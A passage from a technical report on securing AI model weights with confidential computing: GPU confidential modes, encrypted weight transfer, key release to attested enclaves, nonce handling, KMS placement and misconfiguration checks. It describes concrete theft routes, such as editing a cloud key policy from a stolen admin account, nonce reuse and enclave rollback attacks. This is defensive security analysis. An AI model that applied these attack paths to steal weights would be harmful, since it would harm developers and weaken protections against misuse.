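The owner also has to decide who performs the comparison. A verifier inside the CVM can do it using NVIDIA's certificates and approved values, but the owner needs to know that the CVM is running the real verifier. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service can instead check the CPU and GPU reports together, which makes the owner rely on NVIDIA for the verdict as well as the evidence.

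This is reasonable for most developers, since anyone who buys a chip already depends on its maker. It is less reasonable for a developer defending against a state that might infiltrate or compel NVIDIA. That developer would need evidence from outside the attestation system, such as an independent audit of the firmware or physical inspection of sample chips.

### How a block of weights reaches the GPU

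Once the GPU is ready and the CVM has obtained the decrypted weights, the CVM can start loading the model. On the H100, one block of weights probably travels like this:

1. The block starts in the CVM's private memory, where software in the CVM can read it but the host cannot.
2. NVIDIA's CUDA software encrypts the block again, with the key for sending application data to one of the copy engines. It also computes an authentication tag, a short code that reveals any change to the ciphertext.
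3. It places the ciphertext and tag in the bounce buffer described earlier, also called a staging buffer.
4. The copy engine fetches the ciphertext across the PCIe bus, checks the tag and decrypts the block into the GPU's protected memory region.
5. The GPU's computing cores read the weights as plaintext and run the model.

If the host changes a byte in the buffer, the tag no longer matches and the transfer fails.

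Resending an old block doesn't work either. The encryption method, AES-GCM, combines the key with a 96-bit number called an initialization vector, which both ends increase after every message. If the host records message 50 and resends it in place of message 51, the GPU decrypts it with its own count, 51, and the tag doesn't match. The changing number also makes identical blocks of weights produce different ciphertext.

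AES-GCM needs a new number for every message under the same key, so the system must change the key or stop before the numbers run out. NVIDIA warned in August 2025 that running out could crash applications in the eight-GPU Hopper mode. This suggests that only some of the number's 96 bits count messages, since a full 96-bit counter would last about 2.5 trillion years at a billion messages a second. The eight-GPU mode couldn't change keys during a session, so NVIDIA advised shutting down and restarting the CVM, which creates new keys. An operator planning to run a model for months should schedule these restarts.

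The weights remain protected after they reach the GPU. A computing core that uses the protected region cannot write to memory outside it, and trying causes a fault. A copy engine can move data out, but the hardware encrypts it with a key shared with the CVM. A malicious program on the GPU therefore cannot write unencrypted weights into memory that the host can read. To expose them, it would need software in the CVM to decrypt them or a flaw in the hardware.

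Gu and colleagues inferred part of this route. They saw the CUDA software fetch keys for the copy engines and call OpenSSL, but not how the closed-source software moved the weights from there.

A later experiment on a newer GPU supports their account. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid counted calls to OpenSSL's decryption function while copying 8.25 gibibytes from a B200 to its CVM (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). They recorded 17,505 calls covering 8.44 gibibytes. Each call handled about 517 kilobytes, matching the size of the staging buffer. If uploads use pieces of the same size, the 16 gigabytes of weights in a model like Llama-3-8B would reach the GPU in about 31,000 pieces.

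The experiment measured traffic leaving the GPU rather than weights entering it, and it used a different GPU generation. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that the driver bypasses the encrypted buffer when it transfers bulk data.

### Why the GPU's memory holds plaintext

The H100 protects its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with access control rather than encryption, partly because the HBM is in the same package as the processor. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open that package and probe the connections inside.

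The other reason is that the chip would have to decrypt the weights at the full speed of its memory, because the computing cores read them every time the model processes a token. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) argue in *CloakLM* that the overhead would be prohibitive.

Blackwell appears to follow the same design in its main data-centre GPUs. Jain and colleagues say that the HBM in both generations holds plaintext protected by access controls. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential computing keeps data encrypted in GPU memory, but they measured performance and assumed the security properties.

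NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes mention memory encryption for only one of the Blackwell products they cover, the RTX Pro 6000. That card's memory chips are outside the GPU's package, where an attacker could reach their wiring more easily. This exception fits NVIDIA's reasoning about location and shows that the company can encrypt GPU memory when it sees a need, at least on a card with slower memory than HBM.

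The Rubin generation is harder to classify. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack protects "GPU execution, memory, and register states", which could mean either encryption or access control. A buyer who needs encrypted memory should therefore ask for it explicitly.

Because the memory is left in plaintext, a flaw in the firewall or firmware could expose unencrypted weights. The way software stores models also makes theft easier. Jain and colleagues point out that PyTorch and vLLM, a popular program for serving models, put weights in large continuous blocks and read them in a predictable order. Someone with a raw copy of the memory can use these patterns to work out where each layer begins and how large it is.

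Their software, CloakLM, makes those patterns harder to use by shuffling the weights and scattering them across physical memory, with little loss of speed. It could be a useful extra layer of protection, but they say it is meant to make attacks harder rather than keep the weights secret. An attacker who also obtained the map of where the pieces went could reassemble the model.

Plaintext memory also has to be wiped before someone else uses the GPU. Otherwise, a cloud provider could take the GPU from the developer's virtual machine, assign it to another and look for leftover weights. When the GPU resets, SEC2 deletes the shared keys and wipes the memory before the host can access it again. During normal operation, the driver sends SEC2 signed commands to wipe memory that a program has released.

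### What the host can still see

Nertney and Mandakolathur state that every request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, presented at the MLSys conference, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) at IBM and Ohio State found that the contents of most messages are encrypted, but not all the information around them is.

The clearest example is the queue through which the driver sends management commands to the GSP. To interpret the commands they had logged inside the CVM, the researchers extracted the codes for 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's software development kit. The host cannot read those codes directly, because the driver encrypts the body of each command. But it can read the headers, which give each message's sequence number and how many queue slots it occupies, and the pointers that show which message comes next.

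An attacker first has to find the queue in the server's memory, which is easy because the table listing the addresses of all the queue's parts begins with its own address. The attacker can check the start of each 4,096-byte page until one contains that page's own address, then follow the table's other 128 entries to the messages. When a message occupies more than one slot, the number of slots reveals the type of command with high accuracy.

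Knowing the type of a command could help an attacker follow what the GPU is doing or time an attack, but it doesn't reveal any weights. Tampering could be more serious. Gu and colleagues warn that the host could change the queue's pointers to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. They don't demonstrate a theft this way, and the contents of each command remain encrypted. NVIDIA, which has the firmware's source code, is best placed to determine whether some sequence of genuine commands could weaken the GPU's protections.

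The timing signal is less worrying for weights. The researchers timed all 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the GSP over the life of a CVM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so someone watching the queue could tell large transfers from small ones. Even at 4,096 bytes each, the transfers would have totaled only about 18 megabytes. A language model's weights take up gigabytes, so they must be transferred by another route. The timing reveals the size of a management message rather than its contents.

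A weakness in memory wiping affects the weights more directly. SEC2 can decrypt messages but cannot encrypt them, so it signals that a wipe is finished through shared memory, without protection. The host can't alter the signed wipe command, but it may be able to forge that signal. The driver might then reuse memory that still contains weights.

That would not by itself give the weights to the host. The leftover data would remain inside the protected region, and a reset should wipe it before another customer gets the GPU. A thief would need a second flaw to get it out. Gu and colleagues raise the unprotected signal as a possible risk and ask NVIDIA to explain why SEC2 cannot encrypt.

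### Unanswered questions and proposed fixes

The study found no way to steal weights from an H100, but it could not examine the most relevant software, NVIDIA's CUDA code. This code controls how programs and weights reach the GPU, and most of that activity bypasses the open-source driver. The researchers had to speculate about how the code protects the instructions that start each computation, which include the addresses of the data to use. They also found conflicting accounts from NVIDIA of whether the FSP or SEC2 produces the attestation report, though this matters little to a user because both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

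A developer aiming for SL4 needs to know more about the CUDA code, because RAND asks for source code audits at that level. Outside researchers can test how closed software behaves, but they cannot rule out a rarely used code path that sends data unprotected. NVIDIA could give auditors access under a confidentiality agreement without publishing the code.

Gu and colleagues propose several repairs:

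- NVIDIA should encrypt the queue's headers and pointers as well as the commands, and do the same for the exposed parts of SEC2's command channel.
- Management commands should take the same time whatever their size, or include random delays that hide the difference.
- NVIDIA should explain what the 1,042 readable registers do and why the host needs them.

The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA's product security team but do not describe any reply. They noticed one improvement in newer drivers, which use a dedicated key to sign wiping commands instead of reusing one from another channel, but they don't say whether their report prompted the change.

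Blackwell's hardware supports direct encrypted access, which could remove much of the problem, because without a staging buffer fewer messages would have to be exposed to the host. Programmers would also have fewer decisions to make about what to encrypt, and so fewer chances to leave something unencrypted by mistake.

Software support for this was still incomplete in 2026. Linux 6.19, released in February, added initial support for encrypted PCIe links and device authentication, but Gu and colleagues note that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. In June, Asad and Grunseid found them in use on a B200 with version 595. A developer deploying Blackwell should therefore check whether its driver still uses staging buffers, and repeat the tests for exposed headers and registers on its own servers.

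## Encrypting the weights and releasing the key

A protected GPU does little to secure model weights if an attacker can get the key that decrypts them. In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a procedure for storing encrypted weights and releasing the key only to an approved trusted execution environment (TEE). The procedure is a reference design for engineers to adapt and does not describe a system that Anthropic runs. In an accompanying post, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, Anthropic calls the work "just a sketch of our research" and says it is too early to forecast what features will come of it.

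### An attacker who controls everything outside the TEE

The design assumes that the attacker already controls every machine, network and storage account outside the TEE, including the server that hosts it. The attacker may have hacked these systems or may work for the company that owns them.

It also assumes that none of the parties trust each other. The developer owns the model, the user supplies the data, and the service provider runs the machines. The developer assumes the provider would copy the weights if it could, and the user assumes either company would read the prompts.

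An attacker who took over the hypervisor could defeat Anthropic's own version, although the paper's threat model includes that attacker. Anthropic planned to rely on its compute providers, for the time being, to secure the hypervisor and the data centre, because the features for sharing a TEE's encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established.

### From encrypted files to a running model

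The procedure has nine steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and the model's architecture with a data key. A key management service (KMS) then encrypts the data key.
2. The developer uploads the encrypted model and the encrypted data key to ordinary cloud storage, which can be less secure than the TEE because it holds only ciphertext.
3. Software on the host starts a loader program inside a TEE, and the hardware measures it. The TEE can communicate only through one tunnel to the host, which forwards its traffic.
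4. The loader copies the encrypted model into the TEE.
5. The loader creates a fresh key pair. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the measurement and the public key.
6. The loader opens an encrypted connection to the KMS, through the host, and sends the attestation and the encrypted data key.
7. The KMS checks the signature and compares the measurement with its policy. If they are acceptable, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the loader's public key, and returns it.
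8. The loader recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights and loads the model.
9. The loader accepts prompts and returns answers. It must not do anything else with the weights.

The host carries all this traffic but cannot read the weights or the data key. The KMS should send a fresh challenge, as in the attestation exchange described earlier. Otherwise, an attacker who once extracted a private key from a TEE could keep using the matching attestation.

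The loader also has to check that it is connected to the real KMS. If it accepts any certificate, the host can impersonate the KMS. The host could not learn the real data key this way, but it could supply its own data key and a substitute model, and users would then send their prompts to that model.

The same generic loader can load many different models, so its measurement can stay the same for a long time and the parties don't have to repeat their audit for each new model.

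*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, gives a worked example of key release in which an encrypted machine-learning model runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine on Microsoft's cloud. An Intel service checks the hardware's report and issues a token, which the virtual machine sends to a key broker. The broker compares the token with its reference values before it requests the key from the KMS, which then applies its own policy. If different people control the broker's policy and the KMS's policy, one careless or malicious edit is not enough to release the key. NVIDIA also uses a key broker in its software for confidential containers.

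In Bartock and colleagues' example, the model runs on a CPU. On an NVIDIA system, the key policy should also require evidence of the GPU's state. Alternatively, the approved loader can check the GPU and request the key only if the check passes.

### Two keys for a terabyte of weights

Envelope encryption uses two keys. A data key, typically 32 bytes long, encrypts the weights, and a key-encryption key, which stays in the KMS, encrypts or "wraps" the data key. This avoids sending the whole model through the KMS, which would be slow and would expose the weights to another system.

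For a one-terabyte model, the developer stores a terabyte of ciphertext and a wrapped key of about 60 bytes. The wrapped key consists of the encrypted 32-byte data key, a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte authentication tag. The KMS only has to decrypt this wrapped key to unlock the entire model.

This also makes the key-encryption key quick to replace, because the KMS can unwrap the data key and wrap it again without touching the terabyte of ciphertext. But if the data key itself has leaked, the developer has to encrypt the whole model again with a new one, and even that won't protect the weights if the thief has already copied the old ciphertext.

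Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against using the same KMS key for too many copies of a model. If each site has its own key, a key stolen from one site opens only that site's files, and the developer can cut off one site without interrupting the others. Separate keys don't reduce what a thief can gain, however, because every copy contains the whole model.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes an exploratory project that packages model weights as encrypted container images. Container images are a standard format for distributing cloud applications, so the encrypted weights can be distributed like other software. The TEE receives the decryption key only after attestation.

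### Splitting the model into chunks

AES-GCM, the encryption method that GPU-CC uses for transfers, cannot encrypt a terabyte in one operation. The standard limits each operation to 2³⁹ − 256 bits of plaintext, or just under 64 gibibytes (GiB) (NIST, 2007). NIST still lists the standard as final but has decided to revise it.

The limit comes from the 32-bit counter that AES-GCM uses to give each 16-byte block of data a different number. After about 4.3 billion blocks, the numbers would start to repeat.

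A model of one terabyte (10¹² bytes) is 14.55 times the limit, so the developer needs at least 15 chunks. A model of exactly one tebibyte (2⁴⁰ bytes) needs 17, because 16 chunks of the maximum size are 512 bytes too small in total.

Smaller chunks are usually more practical. The loader should not use any part of a chunk until it has checked the authentication tag for the whole chunk, and holding 64 GiB in memory during that check is awkward. With one-gigabyte chunks, the loader can check the model's 1,000 pieces separately.

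The tags alone don't keep the chunks in order. An attacker who controls the storage might swap two valid chunks or replace one with a chunk from an older version. AES-GCM can also authenticate extra information without encrypting it, which lets the developer tie each chunk to a model version, a position and the total number of chunks.

### Choosing nonces safely

Each chunk also needs a nonce, a number that the developer uses only once with a given key. (The initialization vector in GPU-CC's transfers is a nonce.) AES-GCM uses the key and nonce to generate a stream of bits, then flips each plaintext bit where the stream has a 1.

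Suppose a developer encrypts two pieces of data, 1011 and 0010, with the same key and nonce. The cipher XORs both with the same keystream, say 0110, so the ciphertexts are 1101 and 0100. The ciphertexts differ in their first and last bits, which is also where the original pieces differ. A thief who knows the first piece can therefore work out the second without the key.

A developer could easily reuse nonces when it updates a model. If it encrypts a fine-tuned version with the old data key and numbers the chunks from zero again, every nonce repeats. Anyone with both sets of ciphertext could then see which bits the fine-tuning changed. If they had also stolen the old unencrypted weights, they could recover the new ones.

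Reusing a nonce also undermines the authentication tags. According to NIST, an attacker can probably use the ciphertexts that share a nonce to work out the secret value used to compute the tags, and then forge data that passes authentication. NIST considers unique nonces almost as important as keeping the key secret.

The standard allows two ways to choose them:

- **Counting.** Part of the nonce identifies the device or context, and the rest increases with each operation. For the usual 96-bit nonce, NIST suggests 32 bits for the device and 64 for the count. The system must not return to an old number after a power failure.
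- **Random selection.** The system picks at least 96 random bits for each nonce. It must not use one key for more than 2³² operations, about 4.3 billion, because the chance of a repeat grows with every operation.

Encrypting a one-terabyte model in 1,000 chunks stays far below the limit for random nonces. If a storage system instead encrypts the model in 4,096-byte pages, each with a random nonce, one copy takes about 244 million operations. The system would then reach the limit partway through the eighteenth copy under the same key.

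The simplest approach for model weights is to create a new random data key for each version and use the chunk number as the nonce, so the developer doesn't have to track a counter across versions. If the encryption job fails partway through, it should restart with a new key in case the weights have changed.

NIST is considering changes for systems that encrypt much more often. Its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) asked whether to approve methods that derive a new key from a longer nonce. The *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed a wider version of the method that might allow 2⁶⁴ operations per key, but NIST had not yet published a draft standard. A developer that changes the data key with every version doesn't need to wait for either proposal.

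### Where to keep the KMS

A good KMS never reveals the key-encryption key. It only uses the key for someone with permission, so a thief has to obtain that permission instead of the key. The location of the KMS determines who can grant permission.

| Location of the KMS | Main advantage | Who could misuse the key |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's service, in the developer's account | Some services can already check TEE attestations | The provider, or anyone who can edit the key policy |
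| The developer's own server | The cloud provider does not control it | Anyone who takes over that server |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the TEE | Anyone who can get a malicious program approved, or break the TEE |

The cloud provider's KMS is the most convenient choice, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic show how a single stolen account could defeat it. In their example, a developer keeps its encrypted weights and its KMS key on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and a thief takes over an administrator's account. The thief finds the weights and identifies the KMS key that protects them. The key's policy allows only the approved TEE to decrypt, so the thief edits the policy to add another user. The KMS then decrypts the data key for the thief, who can use it to decrypt the weights on any computer.

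This theft bypasses the TEE and its attestation, even though both work correctly. Watching for unusually heavy use of the KMS won't help, because with envelope encryption the thief may need only one request for one small data key. The policy edit is easier to spot. The developer should require a second person to approve any such edit and alert its security team immediately when one is made. It can also give control of the key policy and access to the encrypted files to different people, so that a thief has to compromise two accounts.

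These measures don't protect the weights from the provider, which operates the KMS and may be able to bypass its policy. A developer that doesn't trust the provider with its weights therefore shouldn't rely on the provider's KMS.

Running a KMS on the developer's own server removes that dependence. It prevents attackers from editing the policy through the cloud account, but a hacker or corrupt employee who controls the developer's server could still change it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore overstate the benefit when they say this setup eliminates the risk that an attacker will edit the policy. The developer also has to secure the connection between the KMS and the TEE, protect the stored keys, and write software that checks attestations correctly. A mistake in the attestation check could release the key to a fake TEE.

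The developer should log every decryption, wherever the KMS is. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a server needs to load the weights. This suits a small internal deployment whose servers run for weeks, but a public service that constantly starts new servers would have to keep the KMS online most of the time.

### Why SL4 points to a KMS inside the TEE

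For SL4, RAND requires that the weight key originate in the TEE and stay there, which rules out an ordinary external KMS. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the KMS effectively has to run inside the TEE too. The aim is to prevent any administrator, whether hacked or recruited, from releasing the key.

The difficulty is keeping the key available. Some TEEs that contain a whole virtual machine have no permanent storage of their own and no way to regenerate the same secret after a restart. The key then exists only in the TEE's encrypted memory, and a power failure destroys it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say a developer can avoid this by keeping the TEE running all the time, which requires more complex engineering.

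One way to do that would be to run several KMS programs in TEEs at different sites. Each would give the key to a replacement only after checking the replacement's attestation. Suppose each of three sites has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If failures are independent, all three would fail on the same day about once in a billion days. But a faulty update could stop all three at once, so the developer should update them one at a time. Sharing a key between TEEs also requires a loose reading of RAND's wording.

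The developer could keep a backup of the weights outside the TEE in case every copy of the key is lost. That backup would become the easiest target for a thief. Any unencrypted copy left over from training poses the same problem.

Software updates create another problem. A new version of the KMS program has a new measurement, so the old version needs a rule for deciding whether to give it the weight key. If the old version accepts any program signed with the developer's release key, someone who steals the release key could sign a program that receives the weight key and prints it. Moving the KMS into the TEE therefore makes the systems that build and sign its software as sensitive as the weight key.

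### How each party can trust the loader

To decide whether the loader is safe, the parties can start by auditing its source code. The developer and the service provider can share the code with each other or publish it so that users can inspect it too.

Auditors should look for code that could leak the weights gradually, as well as functions that copy them all at once. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight by its position. It looks harmless, but a thief could call it repeatedly until they had the whole model.

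A source audit also doesn't show that the compiled program matches the source. If the developer compiles the loader, the provider can't be sure that the developer hasn't added code to record users' data. If the provider compiles it, the developer can't be sure that the provider hasn't added code to copy the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three ways to deal with this.

The most convincing way to show that a program matches its source is a reproducible build, in which everyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. One party publishes the program, and the others build their own copies and compare them with it. Every stage has to be reproducible, including compiling the code, making the container image and packaging it for the TEE. If the packaging tool inserts the current time, for example, two builds of the same source will have different measurements.

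If the build is not reproducible, specialists can use binary analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source. This takes more judgement, and they might miss a subtle change. The parties can instead use a loader that an outside organisation or open-source project has already built and checked, but they depend on the quality of those checks.

The parties should also keep third-party code to a minimum, because a flaw in any library can expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting with an empty container image and adding only the libraries that the loader needs. This is harder with NVIDIA's GPU-CC because the confidential virtual machine (CVM) must include NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software, which the parties cannot audit themselves.

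NVIDIA says that in practice companies can agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network connections and a key-release policy, without unrestricted access to each other's source code. But it adds that high-assurance deployments may still require source review, an outside audit or evidence from reproducible builds. SL4 is such a case because of RAND's condition on audited code.

Anthropic's version leaves less code to audit by separating a small trusted loader from the rest of the inference server, which can change often. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed and a secure build system has then signed. Anthropic argues that changes to the untrusted part cannot affect the security of the whole system, but this holds only if the signed programs resist the composition attacks described earlier.

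### Mistakes that leave the key exposed

A developer can set the system up badly even when the hardware is sound. Most setup mistakes leave signs that a reviewer can look for before the weights arrive.

A TEE's debug mode lets engineers inspect the program while it runs, so leaving it on also lets an attacker read the weights. The attestation should show that debug mode is on. AWS Nitro Enclaves, for example, report measurements of all zeros in debug mode. A key release policy that accepts those zeros would release the key to any program running in debug mode. The developer can test the policy by starting a TEE in debug mode and requesting the key for some dummy weights. If the KMS releases the key, the policy is wrong, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that someone could probably decrypt the weights outside a TEE as well.

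The key policy may be too loose, for example because it exempts an administrator, a backup tool or an old test server from attestation. A reviewer can find such exceptions by reading the policy and trying to decrypt dummy weights from an ordinary machine. The KMS log may also contain successful requests without an attestation. The reviewer should list everyone who can edit the policy as well as everyone who can decrypt, since an editor can grant themselves access.

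If engineers replace a flawed loader on every server but forget to remove its measurement from the key policy, the KMS will still release the key to the old version. An attacker who controls a host can then start that version, obtain the key with a genuine attestation and exploit the flaw to steal the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. An approved measurement that doesn't match any loader in current use is a warning sign. A logged key request from a retired version is more urgent, because it may mean that someone is attempting the attack. To confirm that the policy no longer accepts an old version, the developer can launch that version and check that the KMS refuses to release the key.

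An attacker who controls the build system can insert malicious code into the loader before anyone measures it. The developer then approves the altered loader's measurement, and attestation works as usual. An independent build from the audited source should produce a different measurement and reveal the change.

If the independent builder uses the same compromised tools, however, both builds may contain the same malicious code. The builder should therefore get its tools separately and check their signatures. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk reporting that a TEE's build tools were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have altered them. RAND's SL4 list also requires all software to meet Level 3 of SLSA, a set of standards for protecting software supply chains.

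Smaller mistakes can come from copying example code. Bartock and colleagues' demonstration stores administrator passwords in a configuration file and turns off certificate checks to make setup easier. They warn against leaving passwords in such files in production, but a hurried engineer might copy the settings anyway. The table lists other errors to check for.

| Mistake | What an attacker could do | Sign that reveals it |
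|---|---|---|
| The loader doesn't check certificates | Impersonate the KMS | The loader connects to a test server with an invalid certificate |
| Passwords remain in configuration files | Log in to the key broker as an administrator | A search of the host and the loader's image finds them |
| The TEE can contact unnecessary addresses | Send stolen weights out after exploiting the loader | The list of permitted addresses includes some that the loader never uses |
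| The accelerator's protections are off | Read the weights after they leave the CPU's TEE | The accelerator's attestation is missing or shows the wrong mode |
| The developer reuses a data key and nonce | Compare two versions of a model and forge data | The records for two encrypted files show the same key and nonce |

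## Applying the design in clouds, at customers' sites and in training

Releasing the key only to an approved trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the weights from whoever runs the host. That could be a cloud provider, a customer or the developer's own staff, and each has different access to the machine.

| Setting | Who controls the machine | Who should hold the key | Who is best placed to steal the weights |
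|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud | The cloud provider | The developer, outside the provider's control | The provider's administrators, or hackers who take over their accounts |
| Customer's site or foreign data centre | The customer or a local operator | The developer, or an independent party it appoints | Local administrators and anyone who can open the server, possibly on a government's orders |
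| Training cluster | The developer, sometimes with a cloud provider | The developer | Researchers, engineers and anyone who can change the training code |

### Renting the servers

A developer that rents servers leaves many routine decisions to the provider, such as which technicians enter the building and when to update the firmware. Firmware updates change the measurements, so if the provider installs a new version before the developer has approved it, the key management service (KMS) won't release the key and the model can't start. The developer can avoid this by approving new versions automatically, but that lets the provider decide which firmware to trust.

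Renting also limits the choice of hardware. In 2026 Google Cloud offered a preview of its Confidential G4 virtual machines, which NVIDIA describes as the first cloud offering of confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs. They use the RTX Pro 6000, which NVIDIA supports in confidential mode only as a single card, so a model with a terabyte of weights won't fit. For larger models, Google Cloud is extending support to its A4X Max machines, which use NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 racks, according to 新浪网. CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale also support NVIDIA's confidential computing. A developer would need to ask each provider which GPUs it supports in confidential mode and how many can share one protected group.

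The Canadian developer Cohere has documented its rented-cloud service, Model Vault, unusually well. The service gives each customer a dedicated deployment of Cohere's models. On 16 September 2026 the company added an encrypted version at no extra charge (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). The encrypted version combines a confidential virtual machine (CVM) on an Intel or AMD processor with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode.

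Cohere's *Security Model* describes how a request travels:

1. The customer's software checks the service's attestation, using Intel Trust Authority as the verifier, and refuses to connect if the code or hardware is not what it expects.
2. It encrypts the prompt for a key pair that the TEE generated and that Cohere never receives.
3. The load balancer and the cloud provider's network pass along ciphertext.
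4. The TEE decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer for the customer.

Cohere lists itself among the parties that customers don't have to trust, but customers do have to trust the chip makers, Intel's attestation service and the process that builds the virtual machine's image. Cohere also acknowledges that some platform firmware and virtual-device software is closed source, so customers cannot inspect it.

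Kerner was unsure whether the hardware check happens once at start-up or for every request, but a Cohere director said that every inference returns an attestation report. The timing matters more for prompts than for weights, because a customer sends new secrets with each request, while the weights normally enter the TEE once, at start-up.

The service is weaker evidence about weight protection. Cohere's stated goal is to keep everyone else from reading prompts and responses. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* points out that weights pass through GPU memory too, so the same hardware should stop the cloud provider from reading them there. But neither document describes encrypted weight files or a decryption key that depends on attestation. If the weights sat unencrypted in the provider's storage, an administrator could copy them before they reached the TEE. Anyone assessing how well the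 service protects weights would therefore need to ask Cohere how they are loaded into the TEE.

### User privacy and weight security

The best-known services of this kind also exist mainly to protect privacy. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, Meta's Private Processing lets AI work on WhatsApp messages, and Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for users' devices. Each company promises that even its own staff cannot read what users send.

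Google keeps inputs and computations only as long as it needs them to answer a query, according to InfoQ (2025), so a later intruder should find no history to steal. Deleting prompts quickly does not protect the weights, which must stay in memory while the service runs. Spreading users across many machines also protects privacy much more than it protects the weights. If 1,000 servers share a service's traffic equally and each holds a complete copy of the model, an attacker who breaks into one server gets about 0.1% of the prompts but all of the weights. A company could reasonably find a small chance of a server breach acceptable for user privacy but too high for the weights.

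Privacy and weight security also require different checks. For privacy, the user's device must verify the TEE before sending a prompt, and the approved program must not log what it receives. For weight security, the KMS must verify the TEE before releasing a key, and the program must not output weights. Both rely on the same hardware, and elsiejang1's article calls them two sides of the same design, but a company can build the privacy side and leave its weights in ordinary storage.

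One system can protect both prompts and weights if the weights stay encrypted until they reach the TEE that receives the prompts, and if both the user and the KMS check that TEE. Apple's expansion onto Google's cloud is a promising case because one company owns the service and another runs the servers. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes a platform that combines Intel's TDX, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and host software that Apple and Google are opening to outside inspection. Hardware that stops Google from reading Apple users' prompts should also stop it from reading Apple's model in the same memory. However, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla present the platform as a privacy achievement and don't explain how Apple delivers the weights.

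A developer of dangerous models may want to watch for users who seek help with weapons or cyberattacks, and strong privacy makes this harder. If nobody at the company can read the prompts, automated checks have to run inside the TEE, as part of the approved program. Meta takes this approach with its message summaries. But the developer can't easily investigate a suspicious conversation afterwards unless the program is allowed to report some conversations, and users would then want to know exactly which ones. Hiding conversations also makes it harder to spot someone collecting answers to train an imitation of the model. Limits on each account's usage still work, because they don't depend on reading the text.

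### NVIDIA's design for customers' sites

Banks, hospitals and governments sometimes want to run a proprietary model in their own buildings so that their data never leaves. In 2026 NVIDIA published a reference architecture for this, which it contrasts with the two usual ways of supplying a model. A cloud API lets the developer keep its weights but gives it the customer's data. If the developer releases open weights instead, customers can keep their data, but the developer has to hand over the model.

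In NVIDIA's design, the developer ships encrypted weights, and a key-release service lets the customer's server decrypt them only after attestation. The model then runs on site, and the developer sees neither prompts nor answers. The example implementation uses software from Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, and from the security company Fortanix.

NVIDIA divides the work among several parties and specifies what each should never receive:

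| Party | What it controls | What it should not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Weights, the contents of the CVM's image, and the conditions for releasing the key | The customer's infrastructure, stored data or operating logs |
| Customer | Who may use the model, what data goes in, where answers go, and what to log | Plaintext weights or their keys |
| Platform operator | The physical server, its firmware, networking and the launch of the CVM | Plaintext weights, keys or decrypted memory |
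| Supplier of the confidential computing software | Start-up code, the attestation client and patches | Production keys, unless it also runs the key-release service |
| Application developer | The gateway, user permissions and handling of prompts | Plaintext weights or their keys |
| Key-release authority | Approved measurements, verification policy and the KMS | Control of the host or virtual machine |

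The same company can fill several of these roles, but some combinations leave the weights unprotected. A customer that owns the server will often be the platform operator too, which the design allows for. If the customer also became the key-release authority, it could approve its own program to copy the weights to disk. The developer should therefore keep that role or give it to someone the customer doesn't control. Even then, according to NVIDIA, the design doesn't stop a compromised key-release administrator.

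The customer also has to guard against the developer, because a malicious CVM image could send the customer's records back to it. Attestation would confirm only that the image was the agreed one. The customer's best protection is its control of the network. If the CVM can reach only the key-release service and the customer's own systems, a malicious image has few places to send the records. The customer also needs to monitor the connection to the key-release service, because the image could hide data in that traffic.

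NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a version of the design for Kubernetes, the software that many firms use to run applications across a group of servers. Each group of containers runs in its own small virtual machine, mainly to keep the host out of the workload. NVIDIA notes that the operator of the servers also has reason to be suspicious, since a developer's encrypted workload might contain code that attacks the host. The separate virtual machine helps protect against that too.

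Weights are harder to protect at a customer's site than in a large cloud. NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels, and a customer that owns the server can open it in private and take as long as it likes, whereas a cloud technician has to avoid cameras and colleagues. The developer could ask for sealed racks, alarms and inspections, but these depend partly on the customer's honesty.

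The developer can refuse the next key request from a customer it suspects. This stops the customer's servers from loading the model again after a restart, but a server that is already running may keep its decrypted weights until someone shuts it down. The developer could make the approved program stop unless it receives a new authorisation every day, but a failed connection would then cause an outage. Neither measure recovers weights that someone has already extracted.

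### Deployments that NVIDIA and Google have announced

NVIDIA names two deployments at customers' sites that are meant to protect weights. Dell and the AI company SpaceXAI use Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights and business data on Dell's systems. Deepgram, which makes speech models, works with Fortanix to keep its weights and customers' audio encrypted while the models run. NVIDIA, the supplier, describes both only briefly and gives no details of the key policy or any outside audit, so its descriptions are better evidence of commercial interest than of how well the weights are protected.

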